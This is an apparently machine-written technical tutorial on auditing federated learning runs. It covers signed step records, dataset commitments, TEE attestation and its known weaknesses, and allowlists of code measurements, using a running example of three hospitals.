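# Auditing Whether a Federated Learning Run Followed Its Protocol: Approved-Code Lists and Graph-Shape Checks

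## Federated learning and the ways a participant can depart from the protocol

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine learning model together while each keeps its own data. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed it for mobile phones, whose messages and photographs are useful for training but often too private or too large to copy to a data centre. Hospitals, banks and other institutions can use the same method. Each participant trains the shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the changes and sends out an updated model, and the process repeats.

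Since the records stay with their owners, outsiders cannot watch the training. The coordinator receives a long list of numbers from each participant and cannot directly tell how the participant produced them. The participants see little of what the coordinator does with the numbers. Daly, Eichner and colleagues at Google (2024) concede in their retrospective, *Federated Learning in Practice*, that current systems offer little means of verifying the server's work, and that even the clients' work can be difficult to verify.

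An audit of a federated learning run tries to establish afterwards whether everyone involved followed the agreed protocol. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which hardware signs a record of every training step (a step record). An auditor looks up the code behind each record in a list of approved code (the allowlist) and compares the links between records with those that a run that followed the protocol would produce (the expected graph). The system is also called VerifiableFL, its name in an earlier version of the paper.

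### One round of training

A data provider, or client, trains on its own data. The model provider, often called the server or aggregator, combines the results. At the start of round $t$, the model provider holds the current global model, a parameter vector $w_t$ that may have millions of entries. Data provider $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples that nobody else sees.

In federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, the model provider picks a fraction $C$ of the clients at random and sends them $w_t$. Each client divides its examples into batches of size $B$ and works through all the batches $E$ times. For every batch $b$ it computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the error $\ell$ on that batch grows fastest, and takes a small step the other way:

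$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. When the client has finished, it returns its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$. The model provider then takes the mean of these versions, weighted by the number of examples behind each:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k$$

Suppose three clients with 600, 300 and 100 examples take part. Their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a parameter is 2.0 in the current model and the clients return 2.4, 2.1 and 1.5, its new value is 1.44 + 0.63 + 0.15 = 2.22.

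Clients often send only the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of verifiable federated learning by Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, points out that this can save on communication. The new global model is the same as if clients had sent their full models, because the weights $n_k/n$ add up to one and so $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k (n_k/n)\Delta_k$. In the example, the parameter moves by 0.24 + 0.03 − 0.05 = 0.22.

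### Three hospitals, two rounds

Suppose the three clients are hospitals that want a model to predict which patients will need readmission, and a software company is the model provider. Before the first round, each hospital runs a cleaning program that strips names and addresses from its records. The run then has four kinds of step, which follow the division of labour in VerifiableFL.

| Step | Who runs it | Inputs | Output |
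|---|---|---|---|
| T, local training | each hospital | current global model, own dataset | change to the model |
| D, noise addition | each hospital | the change from T | noised change |
| A, aggregation | model provider | the three noised changes | their weighted mean |
| M, model update | model provider | the weighted mean, previous global model | new global model |

The protocol includes Step D because a change to a model can reveal the data used to produce it. McMahan and colleagues describe a simple text model whose non-zero gradient entries correspond exactly to the words a user has typed. Differential privacy (DP) guarantees a limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person or record, and systems usually achieve it by adding random noise.

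T(2,1) denotes training at hospital 2 in round 1, and A(1) denotes aggregation in round 1. Each round has three T steps, three D steps, one A and one M, so the two-round run has sixteen steps. M(1) turns the initial model $w_0$ into $w_1$. All three hospitals start round 2 from $w_1$, and M(2) produces the finished model $w_2$.

### What the specification has to fix

Whether a hospital has deviated depends on what it agreed to. According to Rizzini and colleagues, a protocol specification contains the model's architecture and starting values, the local training rule (loss function, optimiser, settings and number of passes), the conditions for accepting a contribution, the aggregation rule, and any privacy mechanism. In *OPFL*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose checking clients by replaying samples of their work. They want the specification to also state how data is processed and how randomness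 is handled, since nobody can replay a computation without those details.

For the hospitals, the specification must include at least $w_0$, five passes in batches of ten at a stated learning rate, the exact cleaning program, the type and amount of noise, the weights in A, which three hospitals take part, and the order of the sixteen steps. Two rounds is a simplification. Many runs continue until the model stops improving, and their specifications also need a stopping rule.

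Loose wording makes an agreement harder to audit. If the agreement calls for "appropriate" noise, an auditor cannot point to any term that a hospital broke by adding almost none.

### Deviations and their motives

The obvious temptation for a data provider is to do less work. If hospital 1 makes one pass over its data per round instead of five, in batches of ten, it takes 60 small training steps instead of 300 and saves four fifths of the computation. Guo and colleagues mention a similar departure, in which a data provider promises to train on a whole dataset but uses only part of it.

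A hospital can also skip training altogether. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) studies such free-riders among organisations. In the running example, hospital 3 could use one of their tricks at the start of round 2, when it has received both $w_0$ and $w_1$, by submitting $w_1 - w_0$ as its own change. This takes one subtraction, and the result resembles an honest change because it is the average of everyone's honest changes from the previous round. A participant may free-ride to save money or, according to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), because it lacks suitable data or worries about privacy. Nakamura stresses that a participant may begin honestly and stop training partway through, when its budget shrinks or its relations with a competitor in the group worsen. Nakamura also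 stresses that present collaborations rely on legal contracts, which do not technically verify that anyone trains.

A hospital may also leave out steps. It may skip the cleaning program, or run it with a wrong setting, and so train on names and addresses. It may also send the output of T to the model provider without applying D. Guo and colleagues consider an attacker who wants harmful records to count for more, but a hospital that only wants an accurate model also has a reason to skip D, since noise reduces accuracy. The loss of privacy can extend beyond the hospital's own patients. In some designs each client adds only a little noise and relies on the total for protection, so corrupted clients who withhold their noise weaken the guarantee for everyone, as *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) describes.

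A participant can also change its data. After seeing $w_1$, hospital 2 could add or alter records to push $w_2$ in a direction it likes. Or it could leave the records alone and lie about how many it has. If hospital 3 reports 900 examples instead of 100, the total becomes 1,800 and its weight rises from a tenth to a half. Nakamura uses an unweighted mean because reported counts are hard to check. False counts then have no effect on the weights, but a hospital with 100 records gets the same weight as one with 600.

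The model provider can also depart from the protocol, and with wider effects, because it handles every contribution. It can drop hospital 3 from A(1) or reduce its weight, which biases the model towards the other two hospitals' patients. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and Braghino, 2025) warns that the provider can tamper with the parameters to weaken the model's privacy. The provider can also send different models to different hospitals after M(1). The change a hospital returns depends on the model it received, so a model tailored to hospital 2 can reveal more about that hospital's patients than the common $w_1$ would.

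In many systems the model provider also adds the noise. Daly and colleagues report that Google has launched more than thirty Gboard keyboard language models with DP guarantees of $\epsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69 (a smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger protection). These guarantees all assume that the server honestly adds the noise.

None of these departures requires bad faith. A bug in the training code can leave the model in the same state as sabotage, and an auditor who looks only at what ran does not need to distinguish the two.

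### Why testing the model or repeating the training settles little

Testing $w_2$ measures how good the model is but gives little information about how it was trained. If hospital 1 had made four passes over its data instead of five, $w_2$ would probably score about the same. Some deviations even raise the score. If all three hospitals skipped D, the model should do better on a test than an honestly trained one. Rizzini and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret pattern in the input) in such a way that no efficient detector can tell the model from an honestly trained one.

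Repeating the training looks more promising but runs into three obstacles. The first is the amount of computation. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters (tiny by today's standards), for ten rounds with four data providers. Even without any security measures, the run took about three hours, with a high-end graphics processor for each data provider. An auditor would have to repeat all of that computation, and a modern model would require far more.

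An honest repetition of the run would not give the same model either. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and parallel processors do not always add in the same order. These small differences then affect every later step. An auditor comparing the two models must therefore decide how much they can differ before the difference suggests a departure from the protocol.

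The third obstacle is specific to federated learning. To repeat T(1,1), the auditor needs hospital 1's patient records, which federated learning is meant to keep at hospital 1. Su and colleagues get around this by replaying the work inside secure multi-party computation, which lets several machines compute jointly on data that none of them can read. The technique takes a lot of computation, and it handles numbers differently from a graphics processor, so the mismatch in the last digits is unavoidable.

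### Hashes, signatures and attestation

The alternative is to collect evidence while the run is going on. A few standard tools from computer security make that possible.

A cryptographic hash function $H$ turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and finding two inputs with the same hash is infeasible in practice. Two parties can therefore compare hashes to check whether they hold identical copies of $w_1$ without sending the model. A hash does not always hide its input, because anyone who can guess a dataset can hash the guess and compare. To prevent this, the hospital can add a random string, called the salt, and publish $H(\text{salt} \,\|\, \text{data})$, where the bars mean joining end to end. This binds the hospital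 to its data without revealing them.

For large datasets, a Merkle tree is more practical than one hash of everything. If a dataset is split into four blocks with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, hashing the pairs gives $h_{12} = H(h_1 \| h_2)$ and $h_{34} = H(h_3 \| h_4)$, and hashing those two gives the root, $H(h_{12} \| h_{34})$. A change in any block changes the root. Checking the third block requires only $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and the root, and checking one block out of a million requires about twenty hashes. VerifiableFL uses such a tree for each training dataset to check the blocks as the training code reads them.

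A digital signature links a message to the holder of a private key. The holder signs the message with that key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The private key must stay secret, because anyone who steals it can sign any message.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area in which the hardware isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and its administrator. AMD's SEV-SNP isolates an entire virtual machine in this way; Intel's SGX isolates part of a single program. The hardware can also issue an attestation report, a signed statement of which code it has loaded. In the notation of Rizzini and colleagues:

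$$m = H(\text{code} \,\|\, \text{config} \,\|\, \text{init}), \qquad q = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_{\mathrm{TEE}},\; m \,\|\, \text{nonce} \,\|\, ud)$$

The measurement $m$ is a hash of the code, its configuration and its initial state. The nonce is a fresh number supplied by whoever requests the report, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new. The field $ud$ holds any data the measured code may choose to include. The verifier checks the report $q$ by verifying its signature with the hardware's public key and comparing $m$ with the value expected for the correct code.

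A report of this kind describes the program only as it was when loaded, so Hospital 2 could obtain a genuine report for the correct training program and then feed that program the wrong data. To address this, the code can put hashes of its actual inputs and outputs in the report's free field, and step records build on this method.

TEEs are also vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker can sometimes work out the secrets inside by measuring timing, power use or memory traffic. If a TEE proves its identity only once and then relies on a secret session key to protect its connection to the model provider, a hospital that extracts the key can send any update it likes over a connection that still looks attested. Guo and colleagues therefore propose the exclave, an environment that protects only the integrity of a computation and contains no software secrets. The only key that must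 stay secret is the one that signs reports, and it is kept in a separate security processor.

### VerifiableFL's threat model

Guo and colleagues assume that any participant may be an adversary and that any set of participants may collude. The adversary controls the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) on its own computers, can intercept and alter network traffic, and can read memory, including TEE memory, through side channels. It cannot mount advanced physical attacks, such as extracting the signing key from the security processor. This attacker is stronger than is usual in the field. Nakamura assumes that free-riders make up fewer than half of the clients, and Su and colleagues need an honest majority in the committee that does the checking. With VerifiableFL, an outside auditor should be able to tell whether the run followed the protocol even if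 all three hospitals and the software company collude, but the auditor has to trust the hardware maker.

The security goal is to detect whenever such an adversary departs from the protocol in a way that modifies or influences the final model. This goal does not cover a model provider that keeps and studies a copy of every noised change, because doing so does not alter $w_2$.

Guo and colleagues define a verifiable claim as any statement about the training that a trusted observer who saw all of it could have made, such as which code ran, how many rounds there were, or whether a hospital's dataset stayed the same throughout. They do not try to keep the model secret from the data providers, who will all receive it, or to find records that someone poisoned before training began. They also do not promise to prevent departures from the protocol, since a hospital that owns its machines can always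 run something else on them, or shut them down and withhold its records. The auditor then has a gap in the evidence and no grounds for confirming the claim.

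## What the signed record of one training step proves

The auditor's evidence in VerifiableFL consists of step records, each covering one run of one step, such as hospital 2's local training in round 1. Guo and colleagues call a step record an exclave data record. It binds the code that ran to the data that went in and came out, and the security processor signs the combination.

### The parts of a step record

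A record consists of named input hashes, a code measurement, named output hashes and a signature:

$$r = (\mathit{in},\; c,\; \mathit{out},\; \sigma)$$

$$\mathit{in} = \{(\text{name}_i, H(x_i))\}, \qquad \mathit{out} = \{(\text{name}_j, H(y_j))\}$$

$$d = H(\mathit{in} \,\|\, \mathit{out}), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk,\; c \,\|\, d)$$

The $x_i$ are the step's inputs and the $y_j$ its outputs. The measurement $c$ is a hash of the code that the machine loaded into the exclave, and $sk$ is the signing key inside the security processor. Each hash has a name, such as `model_weights` or `training_data`, because a reader can't tell from the hash alone whether it stands for a model or a dataset.

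A small program inside the exclave assembles the record. It monitors what the step reads from disk and the requests and responses that pass in and out, and it hashes each item. When the step finishes, the program hashes the whole list with SHA-256 and passes the digest to the security processor. On AMD's hardware, the free field in an attestation report holds 64 bytes, according to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer by Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026). A SHA-256 digest fits because it is always 32 bytes, however many inputs the record lists.

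The record for T(2,1), hospital 2's training in round 1, could look like this. The layout follows the first version of the VerifiableFL paper, and the hashes are invented and shortened.

```
{
  "issuer": "Hospital 2",
  "feed": "readmission-model",
  "payload": {
    "runtime-claims": {
      "inputs": {
        "global_model":  "9c41...e07a",
        "training_data": "5be2...14d9"
      },
      "outputs": {
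        "local_update":  "d370...8f6b"
      }
    },
    "attestation": {
      "code_measurement": "71fa...c23e",
      "report_data":      "b95d...0a38",
      "signature":        "..."
    },
    "endorsements": "AMD's certificates for the signing key"
  }
}
```

The auditor first checks the certificates, which link the signing key to AMD, and then the signature. Next, the auditor hashes everything under `runtime-claims` and compares the result with `report_data`. If hospital 2 has edited one of its hashes since the step ran, the two values differ. If it has also edited `report_data`, the signature check fails.

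The hardware signature shows that the statement came from a genuine chip, but it does not identify the hospital. In their first version, Guo and colleagues therefore have each participant sign the whole statement again under its own long-term identity, so that hospital 2 cannot later deny making it.

A valid record proves that a program with measurement 71fa...c23e turned inputs with the listed hashes into an output with the listed hash at least once. It doesn't show how many other times the program ran. Anyone who has $w_0$ can hash it and confirm that hospital 2 started from the right model. The record contains no round number, but the hash of the global model shows that the step belongs to round 1.

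If the learning rate and the five passes are set in the measured code, hospital 2 cannot change them without changing $c$. If they are set in a separate file, the record covers them only if it includes a named hash of that file.

### One report at the start, or one record per step

Earlier systems that run federated learning inside TEEs mostly use static attestation, in which the hardware reports what it loaded when the machine started. The model provider can check this report when a hospital first connects.

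On SEV-SNP, the security processor builds the measurement page by page while it sets up the virtual machine. Asad and colleagues describe each step as a hash over the previous value and the details of the next page of memory:

$$m_{i+1} = \text{SHA-384}(m_i \,\|\, \text{page hash} \,\|\, \text{address} \,\|\, \text{type} \,\|\, \text{permissions})$$

The final value changes if a byte changes, a page moves or the pages load in a different order. In a typical setup, this value covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel and start-up files, and the initial state of the processor. It does not cover code that the machine downloads, anything that happens while the machine runs, or disks that it mounts later, where a hospital's patient records are normally kept.

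Suppose hospital 2 trains on its cleaned records in round 1. In round 2, it skips the cleaning and mounts the original records, which include names and addresses, perhaps because someone picked the wrong disk.

| Evidence | Round 1, cleaned records | Round 2, original records |
|---|---|---|
| Static report: program loaded | 71fa...c23e | 71fa...c23e |
| Step record: code measurement | 71fa...c23e | 71fa...c23e |
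| Step record: `training_data` | 5be2...14d9 | a806...77f1 |

An auditor with only the static report cannot tell the two rounds apart, because the report is the same in both. But the step records contain a different training data hash for each round. If hospital 2 also ran its cleaning program in an exclave before round 1, the record of that step lists a806...77f1 as its input and 5be2...14d9 as its output. The auditor can then tell that the hospital trained on the uncleaned records in round 2.

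Hospital 2 would find this hard to hide. If it rewrote the training program to report the old hash, the code measurement would change. If it withheld the record of T(2,2), the noise step that follows would have an input that no recorded step produced.

A new hash can be legitimate. Hospital 2 may have admitted patients between the rounds, cleaned their records and added them to the dataset. In that case, a second cleaning record lists the new hash as its output, and whether the hospital was allowed to add patients depends on the protocol specification.

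However, the code measurement in a step record is static, meaning that it identifies the program as the machine loaded it. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, point out that an attacker can exploit a bug to take over a program after loading and make it produce false outputs without changing its measurement. They name ExclaveFL among the systems whose evidence does not show which code inside the machine produced an output.

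This objection applies to the hospitals. A hostile hospital chooses the data its training program reads, and VerifiableFL trains with PyTorch, one of the libraries in which Chantasantitam and colleagues cite such bugs. Guo and colleagues reduce the exposure by keeping the federated learning framework outside the exclaves, although PyTorch has to stay inside. In their first version they reported that none of the three critical vulnerabilities found in the framework over two years would have affected the code inside the exclaves.

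Chantasantitam and colleagues propose a proof of execution as the remedy. Their system, EVOLVE, rewrites a program so that a monitor checks almost every write to memory and every call whose target is not fixed in advance. The monitor clears a flag if code outside the requested operation touches the output. The hardware then signs the flag together with the input and output hashes. On average, a request took 7% longer for decision trees and 113% longer for small neural networks. EVOLVE would not yet help the hospitals if they train on graphics processors (GPUs), because the monitor cannot observe what a GPU writes. It was tested only on CPU inference, with models of up to 29 MB.

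### The dataset commitment

The value under `training_data` is a dataset commitment, the root of a Merkle tree over the hospital's data combined with a random salt. To make one, hospital 2 packages its cleaned records as a disk image with dm-verity, a standard Linux tool that divides the image into blocks and builds the tree. When the exclave starts, it mounts the disk and compares the root with the commitment it expects. Whenever the training program reads a block, the exclave checks that block against the tree.

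The exclave has to check the data as it reads it because the disk is outside the exclave, under the hospital's control. If the exclave hashed the whole dataset only once, at the start, and then read the data again for each of the five passes, the hospital could swap the records after the hash, and the step record would describe data that the program never used.

When the exclave checks every read against the committed root, it detects records swapped during training. If hospital 2 alters one patient's diagnosis between the second and third pass, that block no longer matches the root, so the exclave rejects it. Hospital 2 can build a new tree over the altered records and start again, but the new tree has a different root, which appears in the next step record.

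The auditor learns very little about the patients. Two equal commitments show that the hospital used the same data in both rounds. A commitment that matches the output of the cleaning step shows that the data went through the cleaning program. The commitments hide the data itself, and the salt prevents outsiders from testing guesses about it.

The hospital has to use the same salt in every round. If it drew a new one each time, the same data would give a different commitment in each round, and the auditor could not tell whether the dataset had changed.

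A hospital can also commit to a full dataset and then train on only a tenth of it. Only the code measurement can rule this out, if the approved program always trains on the whole disk. The commitment also does not reveal how many patients the disk contains, although the hospital's weight in the average depends on that number. To prevent hospital 3 from reporting 900 examples instead of 100, the training program would have to count them itself and include the count in its outputs.

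### Why an exclave holds no secrets

A signature is useful only if hospital 2 cannot obtain one for a false record. Guo and colleagues argue that an ordinary TEE cannot guarantee this against an attacker who can read protected memory.

Ordinary attestation depends on secrets in that memory. On Intel's SGX, the key that signs reports is in protected memory, inside a special enclave. AMD keeps its signing key in the separate security processor, but each virtual machine holds another key that protects its messages to that processor. An attacker who obtains this communication key can pose as the virtual machine and get a genuine signature on any hashes it chooses. Hospital 2 could use this to get a valid record that lists the cleaned dataset for a round in which it trained on the original one. The session key of an attested network connection creates a similar risk.

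There is plenty of evidence for the next premise, that such secrets leak. AMD has published a summary of research that extracted secrets such as key bytes from its protected virtual machines, although AMD regards the work as an alternative way to exploit known vulnerabilities. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports two more attacks that expose data on SEV-SNP. Chip makers do close some of these leaks. Asad and colleagues describe a feature of AMD's current chips that closes one well-known channel by hiding even the encrypted contents of memory from the host, but they still count side channels among the remaining risks.

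The last premise is that a record signed by a separate processor can still be trusted after a leak, provided that the program does not need a key in ordinary memory to obtain the signature. The exclave therefore replaces the communication key with a protected page of memory that only it and the security processor can access. The hardware enforces this with the same kind of check that isolates the rest of the exclave's memory. The security processor identifies the exclave by the page its request arrives on, so the exclave needs no password.

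If hospital 2 could read every byte of its training exclave, it would find its own patients' data, the model and some hashes about to be signed. It already had most of that, and none of it would let the hospital write to the protected page. The hospital could start a second exclave with a dishonest program and request a signature from there, but the resulting report would contain that program's measurement.

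An older design, sealed-glass proofs, also allowed the host to look inside the protected program, but it ran on SGX, so the signing key in memory still had to stay secret. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes programs that also sign hashes of their inputs and outputs, but they can sign repeatedly with one key instead of requesting a new hardware report each time. This takes much less work per signature, but anyone who extracts the key can sign whatever they want. An exclave could safely adopt another of the system's optimizations, which is to put many statements in one Merkle tree and have the hardware sign only the root.

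The aggregation exclave does not keep its contents secret from the software company, so the hospitals must add noise to their changes before anything leaves the building. In many systems, the server adds the noise instead. If the company did this, an exclave could prove that it had added the noise, but the company could still read the changes from memory before adding it.

### What could still make a signature false

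No current processor offers exclaves. To build them on SEV-SNP, AMD would have to define a new type of protected page, extend the access rules to let the exclave that owns the page write to it, and add a command that creates the page when the exclave starts. Guo and colleagues expect these changes to be small because SEV-SNP already has a similar page that the virtual machine can read but not write. They could not make the changes themselves because the firmware is proprietary.

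The prototype uses a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in many computers. It runs in the same virtual machine as the training program, at the highest of four privilege levels, above the training program. The training program writes the digest of its record to a shared memory page. The virtual TPM then signs the digest with a key that the real security processor endorsed when the machine started.

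Guo and colleagues describe the prototype's guarantees as slightly weaker than those of a real exclave, but the gap looks larger against the attacker in their own threat model. The virtual TPM's signing key is in the virtual machine's memory, and an exclave is supposed to work without such a secret. The privilege levels keep the training program away from the key, but they do not stop a host that reads memory through a side channel. If hospital 2 extracted the key, it could sign any record it wanted. The prototype is therefore good evidence about speed and much weaker evidence about security.

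Even a real exclave would protect only against attackers who read memory. An attacker who could change memory could alter the model mid-step and still get a signature. Guo and colleagues concede this in their first version, but argue that flaws that allow this are rarer than leaks and easier to fix. They cite an attack on AMD's earlier technology that, according to AMD, does not affect SEV-SNP.

Later attacks have weakened that argument. One of the two that The Hacker News covered in November 2026 also lets an attacker change memory and forge attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the secret seed behind the signing keys on AMD's Milan processors. The prototype ran its steps without GPUs on processors of that generation.

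An auditor can normally refuse reports from firmware versions with known flaws, because AMD derives a different signing key for each version. But Asad and colleagues explain that an attacker with the leaked seed can forge reports for any version, including the newest. A patch has closed the initial weakness, but it doesn't protect seeds that have already been extracted, so an auditor may have to reject all records from the affected chips.

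Guo and colleagues exclude advanced physical attacks because of the cost and expertise required. Research from 2025 and 2026 makes that reason less convincing. SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* describes cheap equipment that defeated both makers' protections. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged attestation reports on Intel's TDX. AMD acknowledges in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that physical access could allow an attacker to run code on the security processor.

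AMD places such attacks outside SEV-SNP's threat model, which assumes that whoever physically hosts the machine is trustworthy. This assumption is reasonable for a customer who rents a machine in a large data centre, but it fits poorly when a hospital runs the exclaves in its own server room, because the host is then the party the auditor is checking. The first version of the VerifiableFL paper still listed administrators with physical access among the attackers that an exclave withstands.

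Hospital 2 could move its exclave to a commercial cloud, where the hospital's staff cannot touch the hardware. But an exclave is not guaranteed to keep data secret from the machine's operator, so the hospital would have to trust the cloud company with its patients' records, which federated learning was meant to avoid.

### What the records cost

Guo and colleagues measured the slowdown in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with one server and four clients. Each run lasted ten rounds, and the clients added noise after their local training. They compared VerifiableFL with two versions of NVFlare, the Nvidia framework it builds on. One version ran on ordinary virtual machines. The other ran the server and each client in a confidential virtual machine, meaning one protected by SEV-SNP, but kept no records of individual steps. The table gives the loss of training throughput relative to NVFlare on ordinary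 virtual machines.

| Model | Task | Hardware for training | Loss with VerifiableFL | Loss with confidential machines only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | language modelling | one H100 GPU per client | under 10% | 4% |
| DistilGPT2 (82 million) | language modelling | one H100 GPU per client | 6% | 1% |
| BERT (110 million) | finding disease names in text | CPUs | 9% | 4% |
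| MobileBERT (25 million) | finding disease names in text | CPUs | 5% | 4% |
| VGG9 (9 layers) | image classification | CPUs | 9% | 4% |
| LeNet (5 layers) | image classification | CPUs | 11% | 7% |

The performance loss stayed below 12% for all six models, whereas zero-knowledge proofs can make a computation slower by orders of magnitude. LeNet had the largest loss because it is small and trains quickly, so the fixed overhead of the protected machines and the extra communication make up a larger share of the total time.

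Signing causes almost none of the slowdown. Creating and signing a report took about 4 ms with the virtual TPM, and fetching one from AMD's security processor took less than 7 ms, so a real exclave should be about as fast as the prototype. Hashing 1 GB of data takes longer, at 687 ms. GPT-2 occupies about half a gigabyte at four bytes per parameter, so hashing the model before and after local training takes around 0.7 seconds per client per round, in a run that took more than three hours.

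Most of the extra time comes from running each step in its own virtual machine, which lets the hardware attest each step separately but means the machines must package the model and send it to one another between steps. In the GPT-2 run, local training took 73% of the time, the noise step 10%, and the framework's coordination and communication 17%. With VGG9, a much smaller model, coordination and communication took only 3%. The overhead does not seem to grow as more hospitals join, at least at this small scale. Going from one client to four raised GPT-2's throughput by a factor of 2.8 with VerifiableFL and 2.9 without protection.

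Throughput doesn't reflect the full cost, though. VerifiableFL used fifteen virtual machines in these experiments, while the two NVFlare versions used five. Some of the additional machines were small, but a hospital would still have to pay for them.

Disk reads slowed the most. Sequential reads had 62% lower throughput on the integrity-protected disk than on ordinary storage, which Guo and colleagues attribute to checking each block against the Merkle tree. However, only the protected disk was attached to a confidential machine, so the tree may not explain the whole difference. Training the six models still slowed by less than 12% overall, because training involves far more computing than reading. A hospital that trains a small model on a large archive of scans could see a larger slowdown.

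Before the GPT-2 run, Guo and colleagues also had each client use a small classifier in an exclave to remove abusive passages from its share of a collection of Wikipedia articles. This took 257 seconds and lengthened the run by 2%. A program that strips names and addresses might take more or less time, but the hospital would have to run it only once for each version of its dataset.

A hospital may also lack the hardware to produce a trustworthy record of training on a GPU, because the protection has to extend to the GPU itself. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports full support only on the most recent platforms, such as Nvidia's B200. The H100 has to exchange data with the CPU through encrypted buffers, which slows training substantially, according to the paper. The GPT-2 result suggests the delay is tolerable for a small model with one GPU per client, but it provides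 little evidence about larger models that need many GPUs at once.

Older GPUs such as the A100 offer no such protection. A hospital that owns only those would have to run its training step on protected CPUs to get a record of it. Ge and colleagues found that training language models this way was 8.0 to 9.2 times slower than on an ordinary GPU.

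## Code measurements and the list of approved code

The record of T(2,1), hospital 2's training step in round 1, contains the code measurement 71fa...c23e. An auditor can only compare this value with other values and cannot tell from it what the program does. The parties therefore have to agree on an allowlist of measurements, and somebody has to work out what the program behind each entry does.

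### Looking up a measurement

A code measurement is a hash of the program as the machine loads it. In the VerifiableFL prototype, Guo and colleagues package the code for each kind of step as a disk image, as they do with the datasets, and use the root of the image's Merkle tree as the measurement. A mismatch doesn't reveal whether someone corrected a spelling mistake in a comment or deleted the line that adds the noise.

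The program also depends on the software underneath it. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's production system for federated learning, which keeps expected values for four layers: the firmware, the kernel with its start-up options, the operating system image and the container that holds the program. In such a system, a step's measurement is a short series of values, each of which must be acceptable. The hospital example treats the series as a single value.

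Let $k$ be a kind of step and $L(k)$ the set of measurements that the parties accept for it. A record with measurement $c$ passes if $c \in L(k)$. The hospitals' list could look like this, with invented hashes:

```
cleaning       2e90...77b1
training       71fa...c23e   (GPU version)
               0c58...9d11   (CPU version)
noise          e4b7...5a02
aggregation    83d1...fe46
model update   19ac...d8c3
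```

The list has two entries for training because hospital 3 has no suitable GPU. To check the record of T(2,1), the auditor first confirms that it is where the protocol specification requires a training step, then looks for its measurement, 71fa...c23e, under "training". If hospital 2 had altered the program to ignore half its patients, the altered program's measurement would not be there. The same check applies if the software company alters the aggregation program to leave out hospital 3.

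Guo and colleagues describe the allowlist only as a list of acceptable measurements for the tasks in a job. If the auditor used it as one undivided list, hospital 2 could avoid adding noise without running any unapproved code. Suppose one parameter changes by 0.1 in T(2,1). Hospital 2 runs the approved aggregation program on this change alone, where the noise program was due. The weighted mean of a single contribution is the contribution itself:

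$$\frac{n_2}{n_2}\,\Delta_2 = \Delta_2 = 0.1$$

Hospital 2 then sends the result to the software company without noise. Suppose the aggregation program also writes the number of contributors into its output file, so the output's hash differs from the input's. The substitute record has a genuine signature, an approved measurement, an input from T(2,1) and an output that A(1) uses. It connects to the other records as a real noise record would. But an auditor who checks the approved list's entry for "noise" finds only e4b7...5a02 and rejects the record.

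Separate entries help only if each program performs only one kind of step. If a single image contained the code for all five kinds and chose between them on request, its measurement would appear on every line. The record would then have to name the step, and the approved code would have to write that name itself, because a hospital could mislabel the step. VerifiableFL largely avoids this by running each kind of step in its own exclave.

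### Scripts, settings and graphics processors

Whether the measurement covers a piece of code depends on where the code is stored. For example, it covers a training script inside the measured image, but not one that arrives later as a separate file.

| Item | Where it is | Does the measurement change with it? | What else the record needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python script | measured image | yes | nothing |
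| Python script | separate file or request | no | hash of the script as a named input |
| Learning rate or noise level | measured code | yes | nothing |
| Learning rate or noise level | passed at run time | no | hash of the settings as a named input |
| GPU libraries and driver | measured image | yes | nothing |
| GPU libraries and driver | installed after start-up | no | hash of the installed files as a named input |
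| GPU firmware | the GPU itself | no | hash of the GPU's own attestation report |

A Python script is a text file that another program, the interpreter, reads and carries out. The interpreter stays the same whatever script it reads, so an auditor who approves an interpreter that accepts any script has in effect approved every possible program. In Google's system, the access policy (the rule attached to uploaded data that says which programs may process it) contains the full text of the Python program and the expected hashes of the software that runs it. That software runs only that text. The hospitals could do much the same by having the approved interpreter hash each script before running it. Each allowlist entry would then pair a hash of the interpreter's image with a hash of the script. Any files the script imports would also need to be hashed and listed, and a script that downloads the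 newest version of a package at start-up would defeat the check.

Model files can contain code too. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, warn that files in some formats can run code when a program loads them. If the hospitals' training program accepted the global model in such a format, whoever supplied the model could run their own code inside the approved program without changing its measurement. Tan and colleagues would ban these formats in favour of ones that cannot carry code.

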